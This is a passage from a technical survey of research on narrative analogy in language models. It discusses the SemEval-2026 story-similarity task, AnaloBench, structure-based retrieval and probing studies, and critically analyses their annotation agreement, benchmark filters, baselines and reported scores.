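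GPT-3.5 had also written the test's correct answers. When Cheng and colleagues asked it to write new analogies for 40 stories, people accepted 76% of them, about twice its score at recognizing one among four. Writing an analogy may be easier than recognizing one because the writer can replace one thing with another sentence by sentence and has no tempting alternative to reject. The rainwater and seawater stories do match sentence by sentence, and a newer model might use this as a shortcut on the test. Lewis and Mitchell found the same shortcut in Gentner's stories. Researchers have since used the test on systems that write out a story's structure before comparing it.

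### Six dimensions of analogy in fables

Two scales may not cover all the ways stories can match. In *Understanding Narratives through Dimensions of Analogy*, Nagarajah, Ilievski and Pujara (2022) annotated a corpus of fables along six dimensions, from shared superficial attributes to shared relations, structure, and moral or purpose. They then set four tasks of increasing complexity. Language models and systems combining neural networks with symbolic rules had limited success on these tasks.

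Cheng and colleagues report that the annotators agreed very poorly on most of the six labels. The distinctions make sense in theory, but readers apparently could not apply them consistently to whole stories. A model's low score on such labels is hard to interpret if a second person would not have chosen the same ones.

### Plots from Wikipedia

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same language task. In 2026 one of the tasks was to read a plot summary and decide which of two others was more similar to it. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, describe how they ran it. They used English Wikipedia summaries of four to eight sentences, mostly of fiction, and asked annotators to consider three aspects of each story:

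- the abstract theme, meaning its central problems, ideas and motifs
- the course of action, meaning its events, conflicts and turning points, in order
- the outcomes, meaning how things stand at the end

Names, writing style, level of detail and concrete setting do not count toward similarity. The organizers gave no weights for the three aspects and told annotators to follow their intuition about which mattered most in a given story.

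#### The lost purse

The annotation guidelines, which Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues published as *Narrative Similarity*, include an example in which Anna loses her purse and Dan finds it and returns it to her. In one candidate story, Brian loses a backpack of important documents, is terrified, and finds it after an hour of searching. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and returns it. The correct answer is Alex's story because, as in Anna's, another person finds the lost item.

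Structure-mapping theory gives the same answer. Anna corresponds to Alex, the purse to the ring and Dan to Karen, and the relations FINDS(Dan, purse) and RETURNS(Dan, purse, Anna) also hold between their counterparts. Brian's story has nobody in Dan's role.

An earlier example in the guidelines is less clear. Anna loses a purse containing important documents and is terrified. Brian loses a backpack containing only a water bottle, hardly cares, and finds it after an hour. Alex loses a ring, panics, dives for it for hours and never gets it back. The guidelines choose Brian's story as the closer match to Anna's because the lost item turns up. But Alex's story matches Anna's until the last sentence, with the same loss, panic and failed search. A reader who gave more weight to connected events than to the ending could reasonably choose Alex's. The guidelines also state that a third party finds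 Brian's backpack, although in the story "he finally found it".

Other examples are further from analogy. In one, the query story is about a magician who works alone in his tower for years and dies there, and nobody finds his body for decades. The correct match is about a woman who freezes to death after her expedition breaks up, and whose body nobody ever finds. According to the guidelines, only the outcomes are similar. The other candidate is about three friends who enjoy a fishing trip despite catching nothing, so the woman's story is clearly closer, but it is hardly an analogy. Annotators must always choose one of the two, even when neither has the same structure as the query story.

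Hatzel and colleagues describe narrative similarity as a matter of "abstract patterns of causality and progression", which is close to Gentner's idea of structure. But the definition they gave annotators mentions the order of events and not their causes. An annotator following the guidelines could call the stories of the promoted clerk and the clerk who wins the lottery very similar, although only the first is rewarded for her work. Narrative similarity as SemEval defines it is therefore broader than analogy, because good analogies should score well on it but stories that are not analogous can too.

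### Keeping only the triples that divided two models

Two randomly chosen plots usually have little in common, so Hatzel and colleagues needed a way to find plausible candidates. They used story-emb, an embedding model that they had trained to recognize the same story in different words. To keep it from choosing stories with merely similar sentences, they subtracted part of the similarity that an ordinary embedding model found:

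score = story similarity − 0.5 × (sentence similarity)ᵏ, with k = 1.5 or 2

If k is 2, a candidate with a story similarity of 0.80 and a sentence similarity of 0.90 scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.90² = 0.395. A candidate with similarities of 0.75 and 0.60 scores 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.60² = 0.57, so it ranks higher. For each query story, the researchers took the candidate with the highest score and another from around the 98th or 99th percentile. Annotators then decided which was more similar to the query, and they often disagreed with the ranking.

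The researchers gave each triple to two commercial language models before showing it to annotators, and kept it only if the models chose different stories. In pilot tests without this filter, the models did very well without any examples, and the annotators beat them by only a small margin. The filter was meant to save the annotators' time for difficult cases, but it also means that the scores reflect performance only on triples where the two models disagreed.

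When two models disagree about which of two stories to choose, exactly one of them matches the answer key. The two models' scores on the triples the filter keeps must therefore average 50%, however good the models are. Suppose two models each get 90% of all triples right and make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 triples, both are right on 810 and both are wrong on 10, which leaves 180 for the benchmark. Each model is right on 90 of these. A better model that scored 78% on the 180 could be right on about 95% of the original 1,000.

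The filter also removes triples that both models get wrong in the same way. If both chose the wrong story because it had more surface similarity, as the GPT models did on ARN, the filter would discard the triple. SemEval's triples are therefore the ones on which models are most uncertain, but not necessarily the ones that mislead them most, so a high score on SemEval would not show that a model had overcome the weakness found on ARN.

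### How far the annotators agreed

Twelve experienced annotators, all native or near-native speakers of English, judged the remaining triples. Two annotators agreed on 831 of the 1,237 triples (67%). The researchers obtained a third opinion on 208 of the 406 disagreements and dropped the rest. The final 1,039 triples consist of 39 samples, a development set of 200, and two test sets of 400 each.

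Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.33. The annotators picked whichever story came first 58% of the time, so two people choosing at random with that habit would agree on about 51% of triples (0.58² + 0.42²). The annotators actually agreed on 67%, about a third of the way from 51% to perfect agreement. Two of the competing teams had people judge small samples of the triples again and found almost the same agreement, 0.31 and 0.32.

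People probably agree more about stories in general than this suggests, because the filter had already removed the triples on which two models agreed, and probably most of those on which people would agree too. As with the fables, people agreed less on the parts of the judgment than on the judgment as a whole. Agreement on whether the theme or the course of action had contributed significantly to a decision was close to chance (0.05 and 0.07), and it was only 0.11 for the outcome. One reason is that the annotators ticked the theme for 98.6% of their choices, so this label carried almost no information.

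#### Estimating a label ceiling

The label ceiling is the highest expected score for a perfect system when the answer key contains mistakes. Hatzel and colleagues estimated it by assuming that each triple has a true answer, all triples are equally hard and all annotators are equally good. Under these assumptions, the observed agreement implies that each annotator is right about 78% of the time. Two annotators then agree on the right answer in 61% of cases (0.78 × 0.78) and on the wrong one in 5% (0.22 × 0.22), so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. When they disagree, a third opinion settles the label and is right 78% of the time. Overall, about 89% of the labels are correct, and this is the estimated ceiling.

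Hatzel and colleagues call 89% an upper bound because triples are not equally hard. If instead some triples had an obvious answer and the rest were coin flips, about a third would have to be obvious to give 67% agreement, and the best possible system could expect to match only about 70% of the final labels. The best systems have beaten that figure, so this alternative is too pessimistic. The true ceiling is probably between those systems' scores and 89%.

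### What the systems scored

Teams could enter systems that read all three stories and choose one, or systems that turn each story into an embedding without knowing which other stories it will be compared with. An embedding system is right on a triple if the query story's embedding is closer to that of the story people chose than to the other story's. The two kinds of system had different test sets from the same source. There were 44 entries for the direct choice and 27 for embeddings. The organizers disqualified another team, which had led the public ranking, for using several accounts to work out the test answers.

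| | Direct choice | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Counting shared words | 56.25% | |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 67.00% | |
| e5, an ordinary embedding model | | 66.75% |
| Best team | 78.00% | 72.00% |
| Best teams combined | 79.25% | 73.75% |

The COGNAC team (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) won both contests with the system described in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4*. For the direct choice, the system asks a language model the same question several times and takes the majority answer if the votes largely agree. If they are split, it divides each story into theme, course of action and outcome and compares these separately. The team tried scoring each component and adding the scores with learned weights, and also tried having the model reason through the components in writing. Hatzel and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally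 well, but written reasoning needed much more computation.

*CascadeMind at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Kawada and Holyoak, 2026) found that a language model was right more often when its repeated answers agreed. Kawada and Holyoak asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for eight answers to each question in a sample from the development set. At least seven answers agreed on 74% of the questions, and on those the majority was right 85% of the time. On most of the rest, they collected 32 votes, and the majority was right only 67% of the time. Exact ties went to a set of simpler measures, such as word overlap, which were right 61% of the time. Those measures had scored 99.5% on practice triples that language models had written for the competition, but only 53% on the development triples as a whole. Model-written stories evidently contain shortcuts that real plots lack, which is a reason for caution about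 StoryAnalogy too.

The winning method for embeddings had a model describe only the course of action, then embedded that description with Google's gemini-embedding-001. Embeddings of full stories, themes or outcomes did worse. Tran and Dinh (2026), *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, got mixed results from replacing names with placeholders such as "Character_A", which seems a natural way to reduce surface similarity further. Their best embedding model improved from 66.5% to 69.25% on the direct choice, while the other three got worse.

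Embedding systems that matched people's judgments better also tended to place stories of the same genre close together (a correlation of 0.67). This may be because plots of the same genre develop in similar ways, or because the systems scored well partly by recognizing a thriller or a romance, which requires little understanding of how a particular story's events are connected.

#### Comparing the winner with one person

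COGNAC's score of 78.0% isn't directly comparable to a single annotator's estimated accuracy of 78%, though Hatzel and colleagues describe the two as roughly on par. The annotator's accuracy is estimated against the true answers, while COGNAC was scored against a key in which about 11% of the answers may be wrong. Under the organizers' assumptions, a new annotator would match the key only about 72% of the time (0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11). If COGNAC's mistakes were unrelated to those in the key, its accuracy against the true answers would be about 86%.

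That estimate is rough, since an ambiguous plot could mislead people and models in the same way. But it fits a result from the COGNAC team, who had people relabel the 39 sample triples and found that language models matched the official labels better than those people did. The best system probably predicts the official labels better than a typical annotator would.

The small differences between teams mean much less. With 400 test triples, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the runner-up was only nine triples, or about 2 points, behind. The teams built their systems around the start of 2026, so the scores are also weak evidence of how well the strongest models available by the end of that year would do.

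### Triples with more than one good answer

In the test set, 74 of the 400 triples for the direct choice needed a third opinion. On average, the entered systems matched the label on 60% of these and 68% of the others, so they tended to have slightly more trouble with the triples that people found hard. Hatzel and colleagues also reread triples that nearly all the systems had missed. They found no clear mistakes in the labels, but the triples were highly ambiguous.

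One example starts from a summary of *The Prophet*. A holy man is about to sail home after twelve years in a foreign city when a group of people stop him, and he talks to them about love, work, death and much else. In the first candidate story, a poor workman visits Amsterdam and asks who owns a fine house and a loaded ship, and later whose funeral is passing. Each time he hears "Kannitverstan", meaning "I can't understand you", and takes it for a rich man's name. He concludes that death treats everyone alike and feels better about his poverty. In the second, a successful architect leaves his family and comfortable home, then searches for traces of the past with a young history professor so that he can design a monument for Santiago.

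Only 8 systems chose the official answer, the architect. A reader could argue that the prophet and the architect are both between an old life and a new one, or that the prophet and the workman are both strangers in a city and their stories are both about what people should think about death. Neither story is analogous to the prophet's in Gentner's sense, so her theory would not settle the question. Counting one answer as right and the other as wrong scores systems partly on whether they share the tastes of two or three annotators.

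Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* that a story can have several equally valid readings and that a prediction system should use this variety. They had three open models answer each question as 31 different characters, including a literary critic, a psychoanalyst, a taxi driver and a pirate, and took a majority vote. The vote was right 75.8% of the time on the development set, where the best single character scored 67.7%, and 70.25% of the time on the test set.

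The feminist literary critic had the lowest accuracy, 63.6%, and the tour guide had the highest. Other expert characters were also right less often when their answers contained words such as "female" (56.5% with that word, 66.6% without it). Upravitelev and colleagues suggest either that gender did not affect the similarity judgments behind the answer key, or that the key leaves out some valid readings. The evidence for the second possibility is weak because the correlations are tiny and plots that prompt such words may be harder to compare, as the researchers acknowledge.

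The characters' answers also varied less than their descriptions suggest. Agreement between characters was as high as 0.73 within a single model but fell to 0.42 when the researchers pooled all three models, so changing the model affected the answers more than changing the character did. Real readers with different backgrounds might disagree in other ways.

Hatzel and colleagues have published each annotator's choices and comments with the final labels, and recommend that future work account for the variation. A benchmark could then reward a system for being undecided about a triple that divided its readers, whereas accuracy gives it full credit or none, depending on the third annotator's choice. But with only two or three judgments per triple, the data can't distinguish triples that divide readers evenly from those on which most people would agree. Distinguishing them would take perhaps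 twenty readers per triple, and an initial selection that did not depend on which stories confuse language models.

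## Finding analogies in long stories and large collections

SemEval's plots were a few sentences long, and each system chose between two of them. In practice, a useful analogy may be part of a long account full of irrelevant detail, with no shortlist to choose from. *AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on longer stories and larger sets of candidates.

### From one sentence to thirty

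Four of the researchers wrote the material themselves because a trial with crowd workers had produced poor analogies. Each writer received a sentence containing an idiom or metaphor and wrote an analogous sentence on another topic, using three random words to encourage creativity. A separate reviewer then checked the pair. One pair is "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade".

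Since a sentence could appear in several pairs, the researchers joined the pairs into clusters. If sentence A was analogous to B and B to C, all three went into one cluster. They checked the clusters by hand and merged those with the same pattern, which left 340 sentences in 47 clusters of about seven.

Analogies can weaken along such a chain. One cluster contains a man who dances off a sugar high and falls asleep, someone who vents his rage and sits down meekly, and weather that turns pleasant after a stormy week. All three go from agitation to calm, but only the two people do so by using up their energy.

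GPT-4 then expanded every sentence into a story of about 10 sentences and another of about 30. The longest versions average 553 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with 21 for the originals. Ye and colleagues expected the longer versions to keep the original sentence's pattern and surround it with noise.

### Choosing one story of four

In the first task, the model reads a query story and four candidates and answers with a single letter. One candidate comes from the query story's cluster and the other three from different clusters. The writers avoided shared topics, and the wrong answers were not chosen to resemble the query story, so nearly every question pairs a far analogy with far distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

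| | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 35.6 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.5 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 50.0 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude 2 | 68.2 | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 46.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

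Every model did worse on the expanded stories. Ye and colleagues also concluded that larger models have little advantage when the stories are long. Their results support this at 30 sentences, where the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Tulu 2 beat the 7-billion-parameter versions by only 3 or 4 points. At 10 sentences, however, the larger versions led by 13 and 26 points, and size helped Tulu 2 more than it did on single sentences.

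At 30 sentences, the open models all scored close to 25% regardless of size, possibly because none was good enough yet for size to make a difference. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, rose above this plateau and scored twice as high as GPT-3.5 on the same stories. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so its lead can't be credited to scale alone.

### How far GPT-4 was behind people

The human scores come from three people who had not helped build the benchmark. They answered 50 questions at each of the two shorter lengths and 30 at the longest. They first answered alone, then discussed any disagreements until they settled on one answer. The scores in the table are therefore for the group's final answers, and each person would probably have scored lower alone.

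With so few questions, the committee's 22 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 56% to 86%. GPT-4's 60.7% is within that range, and its scores at the other two lengths are also within the corresponding ranges.

GPT-4 looks much worse when it is compared with people on identical questions. To exclude faulty items, Ye and colleagues rescored the models on only the questions that people had answered correctly. GPT-4 got 91.7% of these right when the stories were one sentence long (which works out at 44 of 48), 58.3% at ten sentences (21 of 36) and 22.7% at thirty (5 of 22). Even if it had answered the other eight thirty-sentence questions correctly, it would have scored only 13 out of 30 (43%) on the set given to people.

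A model with a true accuracy of 60.7% would get five or fewer right out of 22 about once in 3,000 tries. The two results might come from different runs, or the 30 questions might have been unusually hard for GPT-4, but Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference. In their introduction, they report a gap of 28.8 points between GPT-4 and people on the longest stories, but their main results imply a gap of 12.6 points. People probably did better than GPT-4 on long stories, but the size of their lead is unclear.

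### Whether the expanded stories still match

The three people all agreed on 47 of the 50 single-sentence questions, but on only about 70% of the ten-sentence questions and 73% of the thirty-sentence ones. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer stories being harder. However, the people found thirty sentences easier than ten, because the extra detail helped them tell the candidates apart, and their accuracy was about the same at both lengths. Agreement dropped when the stories were first expanded from one sentence to ten, which suggests that GPT-4's rewriting may have blurred some of the analogies.

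To check the rewriting, Ye and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude 3, whether each original sentence followed from its expanded version. It did in 95% of the ten-sentence stories and 97% of the thirty-sentence ones, compared with 1% and 3% for randomly paired sentences and stories. A story can pass this check without being built around the sentence. In GPT-4's version of "All that glitters is not gold", a traveling merchant sells villagers "real gold" treasures that turn out to be polished brass. The last paragraph repeats the proverb word for word, so the story would pass whatever its plot.

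For another experiment, Claude 2 expanded the same proverb into a story with a different structure. Lisa tries on a gold necklace with emeralds, finds that it is very expensive, and happily buys a silver chain with a pearl instead. Nobody deceives her, she loses nothing, and the necklace is real gold. A proverb contains so few events that the model expanding it has to invent most of the plot. Two sentences from one cluster could easily become stories that share little besides a moral, like some of ARN's pairs.

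The opposite problem is that stories from different clusters may become too similar. Ye and colleagues noticed this when choosing GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how much its writing varies. Low temperatures produced stories that were much alike, and high ones produced stories that strayed from the original sentence, so the team chose a value in between.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that newer models also write similar stories. They collected stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and chose the more similar of two others. When a model had written the reference, they chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. The stories they compared shared a prompt, unlike those in AnaloBench, so the effect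 on AnaloBench is probably smaller. But any drift toward a standard plot makes the wrong answers more plausible.

GPT-4 also answered questions about stories it had written, which could have inflated its scores. Ye and colleagues checked this by testing it on Claude 2's expansions, where it scored 69.7% at ten sentences and 57.6% at thirty, close to its scores on its own expansions. This rules out a large advantage from authorship, but not blurring, because models wrote both sets of stories.

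### Finding ten stories among two hundred

In the second task, the model reads a query story and a numbered list of 200 stories, then names the ten most analogous to the query. About six of the 200 are correct for each query. The list takes about 4,000 tokens when each story is one sentence long and 110,000 when each is thirty sentences long. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 could read that much at once, so Ye and colleagues tested just those two.

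| Correct stories among the first three named | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude 2 | 10.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

The baseline that Ye and colleagues call random, which scored 3.9%, is actually the fixed list "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10". The prompt used that list to show the required format, and the researchers noticed that both models tended to copy it when the task was hard. On the longest stories, GPT-4 Turbo's scores for its first three and first five choices exactly matched the baseline's. It probably copied the example most of the time instead of attempting the task, in which case its scores don't measure how well it could compare the stories.

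GPT-4 Turbo's precision on these stories was identical to the baseline's, and its first correct story ranked almost equally high. Its mean average precision (MAP) was 10.8%, against 1.7% for the baseline, which makes it look better than copying. But the researchers may have computed MAP differently for the two, so precision is the safer measure.

This task has no human score because Ye and colleagues judged that it required too much reading. That is true of the longest version, which has more than 6,000 sentences, but a person could read the 200 single sentences in about 15 minutes.

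#### Length or number

A list of long stories is hard to search for two reasons, the amount of text and the number of candidates. Ye and colleagues tried to separate them by fixing the total length at 1,500 tokens and giving Tulu 2 as many stories as would fit. With s stories, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/s, so they rescaled each score:

scaled accuracy = (accuracy − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s)

Tulu 2 chose correctly 5% of the time among 72 single sentences, 29% among six ten-sentence stories and 38% among three thirty-sentence stories. Scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect solver scores 1, these accuracies are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.07. Ye and colleagues could not tell from these results whether story length or total length matters more.

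On the four-way task with single sentences, the same model scored 71.8%, a scaled accuracy of 0.62. Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 72 reduced the scaled accuracy almost to zero, although the whole list was only 1,500 tokens long. Some fall is unavoidable, because a list with 71 wrong answers is more likely to include an attractive one than a list with three, and the rescaling doesn't correct for that.

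### A missing mechanism

Ye and colleagues conclude from the two tasks that language models "lack some key mechanism to think analogically", because performance on long stories doesn't improve with model size and people manage such stories with relative ease. The first reason holds only for open models scoring close to chance, and the second overstates human performance, since the committee was right 73% of the time.

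Poor reading of long inputs is a simpler explanation for the near-random scores on the longest lists. Even in August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models reached only about 70% accuracy on questions that required reasoning across 100,000 tokens of documents, and those questions were not specifically about analogy. A control task, such as finding the story in the same list that mentions a fallen tree, could have separated the two explanations, but AnaloBench has none.

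Long inputs can't explain the four-way results, because a query story and four candidates, each thirty sentences long, come to only about 2,800 tokens. Requiring a single-letter answer may be part of the explanation, since it left the models no room to work out what each story was about. On ARN, the GPT models gained up to 30 points on far analogies when they first wrote down each story's message. Ye and colleagues did not try this step on AnaloBench, but if it raised GPT-4's score on the long stories to near its 89.1% on single sentences, the difficulty would lie in condensing a story, not in comparing patterns.

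### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun either AnaloBench task on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the claim that scale hardly helps with long stories or large collections is untested on current models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) lists scores for GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, but these are almost certainly Ye and colleagues' GPT-4 scores under the wrong name, because they are identical at all three lengths (0.891, 0.665 and 0.607).

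*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) used AnaloBench's material with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but asked the models to write analogies rather than recognize them. It also checked for memorization in its three datasets by hiding some of the words in each text and asking the models to restore them. The highest exact-match rate was 14%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro when given 80% of the text. This is reassuring for anyone planning a rerun, though a model could fail to reproduce the exact wording and still have learned which sentences belong together.

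The closest newer result on searching a collection is from McGovern and colleagues, who had models rank 20 ARN stories for each query story. The models scored every candidate from 0 to 10 and explained their top three. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached a MAP of 0.82 and ranked a correct story above an incorrect one 89% of the time. Two Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, reached a MAP of 0.35. They ordered such pairs correctly 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing, so a MAP of 0.35 is roughly chance level on this test.

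The small models here did no better than guessing, while the large ones did well. The large ones also had newer and better training, so size may not be the cause. The test is also easier than AnaloBench because ARN's stories are short, there are 20 candidates rather than 200, and some of the correct stories are near analogies. The result makes it less likely that language models lack a mechanism the task requires, but it doesn't show how these models would do with thirty-sentence stories.

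### Searching by structure

A collection much larger than 200 stories won't fit in a prompt, so a search program usually turns each text into an embedding in advance and looks up the ones closest to the query. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested how well this works when the right answer shares the query's structure but not its wording. They used mathematics problems and records of simulated household tasks, not stories.

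In the mathematics test, embedding models searched a collection of 117,088 problems for a reworded version of each of 500 competition problems. The collection also contained decoys that kept the original wording but changed the mathematics, for example by flipping an inequality. Under the heaviest rewording, neither of two commercial-grade models ranked the right problem first for any query. One ranked it in the top ten for 55% of queries and the other for 21%. In at least 95% of all misses, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the right one did.

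The household tasks are closer to analogy because the same procedure, such as heating something and putting it somewhere, recurs with different objects. The better embedding models ranked a correct answer first about 75% of the time when correct answers could involve the same objects as the query. When correct answers had to involve a different object and a different container, the models did so 11% and 8.5% of the time, below the 14.1% expected by chance.

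Rashid and Kellis then gave the first ten results to a language model, which picked the best. They measured the share of the recoverable gap that it closed:

share = (first-place rate after − first-place rate before) / (top-ten rate − first-place rate before)

The best result on heavily reworded problems came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ranked the right problem first for about a quarter of the queries, closing 44% of the gap between 0% and 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed only 5% of that gap, although it was the best of the three models on lightly reworded problems. Some of the gain may come from memory, since Flash-Lite did better on problems from famous competitions.

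This two-stage search works much like MAC/FAC, Gentner's model of human recall, and has the same weakness, which is that the second stage cannot recover an answer the first stage misses. Even the better embedding model left the right answer out of its first ten results for 45% of the heavily reworded problems.

Searches work better when they start from a description of what to look for. Folklorists keep indexes of motifs, which are striking elements that recur in tales. Alyami and Finlayson (2026), in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, trained and tested programs to find 200 motifs in the text. Their best system, a Llama 3 model with extra training on the task, reached 0.85 on F1, a score that combines the share of its finds that were correct with the share of all occurrences it found. Many motifs are concrete things, such as a viper with a human face, which a program can find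 without comparing plots. A few are closer to the moral of a story, like "Clothes make the man", which the index applies to a weaver who sees a host honor guests for their splendid dress.

Embeddings can also be trained to ignore surface similarity. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 five-sentence stories. Each came with a retelling of the same plot and a look-alike with a different main event, and the training moved the story's embedding toward the retelling and away from the look-alike. They then used the embeddings to predict which sentence in a story readers would consider most important. The predictions correlated with readers' choices at 0.44, compared with 0.21 for a model trained on the same texts in the ordinary way and 0.50 between two groups of readers.

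The look-alikes are near distractors, so this training targets the mistake that the embedding models made in Rashid and Kellis's tests. But a retelling shares the original's plot and often much of its cast, so it is a much closer match than a far analogy. Sterner and colleagues did not use their embeddings to search for analogous stories, and a model that places two tellings of the clerk's promotion close together might still place the gardener's story far from both.

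## What models represent, and what explicit structure adds

A model might represent the match between two stories internally and still choose the wrong story, so some researchers examine the internal activity of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Others have a model write out each story's structure, then use a separate program to compare the structures.

### Probing for a shared proverb

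As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the lists from one layer. For example, they might label thousands of words as nouns or not, then train the probe to predict the label from the numbers alone. If the probe also labels new words correctly, that layer contains easily readable information about which words are nouns.

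A large probe could learn the task itself instead of reading off what the model has computed, so researchers keep probes small. But even a small probe can find information that the model never uses, as Yonatan Belinkov has warned. McGovern and colleagues repeat this warning, and therefore compared what probes could extract from a model with what the same kind of model answered when prompted.

They used the 872 ARN stories that had passed their grammar filter and, as ARN does, counted two stories as analogous if they shared a proverb. Each query story had a pool of near and far analogies mixed with near and far distractors. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters read each story separately, and the researchers averaged the numbers for its tokens into one list. For a query with list a and a candidate with list c, the probe received a, c, the absolute differences |a − c| and the products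 a × c, and produced a score s. Training reduced the quantity

−log σ(s(analogous story) − s(distractor))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the analogous story outscores the distractor by a wide margin. The researchers trained on 80% of the data and tested on stories the probe had not seen, repeating this with five different splits.

| Method | MAP on ARN stories |
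|---|---|
| Llama 1B, cosine similarity without training | 0.324 |
| Llama 1B, linear probe | 0.347 |
| Llama 1B, small neural network as probe | 0.351 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.349 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.348 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.818 |

McGovern and colleagues describe the probes' performance as moderate but consistent, and conclude that the small models encode narrative analogies weakly. The probes' scores support that conclusion only if they are higher than a random ranking would score.

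### What a random ranking scores

Many researchers take chance mean average precision (MAP) to be the share of correct items in the pool. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that this is too low for small pools. With two correct items among five, the share is 0.40, but the ten possible rankings have average precisions from 0.33 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.593. The gap between the share and the mean falls below 0.01 only when the pool has about 600 items.

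Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, give a formula for the exact value. When the ranking covers the whole pool, it simplifies to

chance MAP = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m) × H / (N × (N − 1))

where N is the number of candidates, m is the number of correct ones, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 20 candidates, H is about 3.60. Five correct stories then give 4/19 + (15 × 3.60)/(20 × 19) = 0.35, and four give 0.31.

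McGovern and colleagues used 20 candidates for prompting but don't state how many were correct. When prompted, the small models ordered pairs of stories no better than chance and had a MAP of about 0.35. Random ordering would give about the same MAP if five of the 20 candidates were correct.

If the probes had similar pools, they were at chance too. Training would then only have raised the score to chance from slightly below it, where cosine similarity scored 0.324, as one might expect when ARN's far analogies are the stories least similar to the query. The results by layer fit this reading, since probes on single layers all scored between 0.33 and 0.35, as would happen if no layer held the information. If the probes' pools had only four correct stories, however, a score of 0.35 would be a small but real improvement over chance.

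The method seems to work, since similar probes could find events and characters in literary texts. One explanation for the failure on analogies is that averaging over a whole story blurs the order of events and who did what to whom. Another is that the models read each story alone. A person reading about the promoted clerk may not think "patient work pays off" until they also read about the gardener.

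The largest gap in the study is between the small models and the two commercial ones, and probing can't explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but don't release their parameters, so outsiders can't train probes on these models. The study therefore has internal data only for models that can't do the task. A large open model that ranked the stories well would be the most informative to probe.

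### Neighboring phrases in a sermon

Probes did far better than prompts on the same study's second task. An expert had marked groups of phrases with parallel form, such as "health might be wounded, life might die", in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. Given one phrase, a model had to find its partners among other phrases from the same sermon. The probe on Llama 1B reached a MAP of 0.93, but the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues see the gap as a sign that small models have knowledge they fail to use, hence the paper's title, *When Models Know More Than They Say*.

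However, a scorer that used only the number of tokens between two phrases reached 0.984, and adding the model's internal representations barely changed the score (0.985). Parallel phrases are usually next to each other, and because the model had processed the whole sermon, its representations of neighboring phrases probably reflected much of the same context. Even untrained cosine similarity scored 0.89.

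The prompted models, by contrast, received the candidates in random order with 50 tokens of context, so they had little information about position. This difference explains at least part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.18. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 from the prompt, so the phrases and their immediate context were enough for a strong model.

### Reading two stories together

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, had models read the stories as a pair. They used StoryAnalogy's 360 multiple-choice questions without the random stories, leaving the far analogy and the near distractor as the choices. They asked each question in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Gemma-2-9B got 219 questions right (61%), Qwen2.5-14B got 197 (55%) and Llama-2-13B got 150 (42%). A model that guessed independently each time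 would average 25%.

Lee and colleagues paired each query story once with its analogy and once with its distractor. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, at the last token of each pair. A linear probe was then used to tell the two kinds of pair apart. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, the probe's accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that models form a representation of analogy distinct from similarity of wording.

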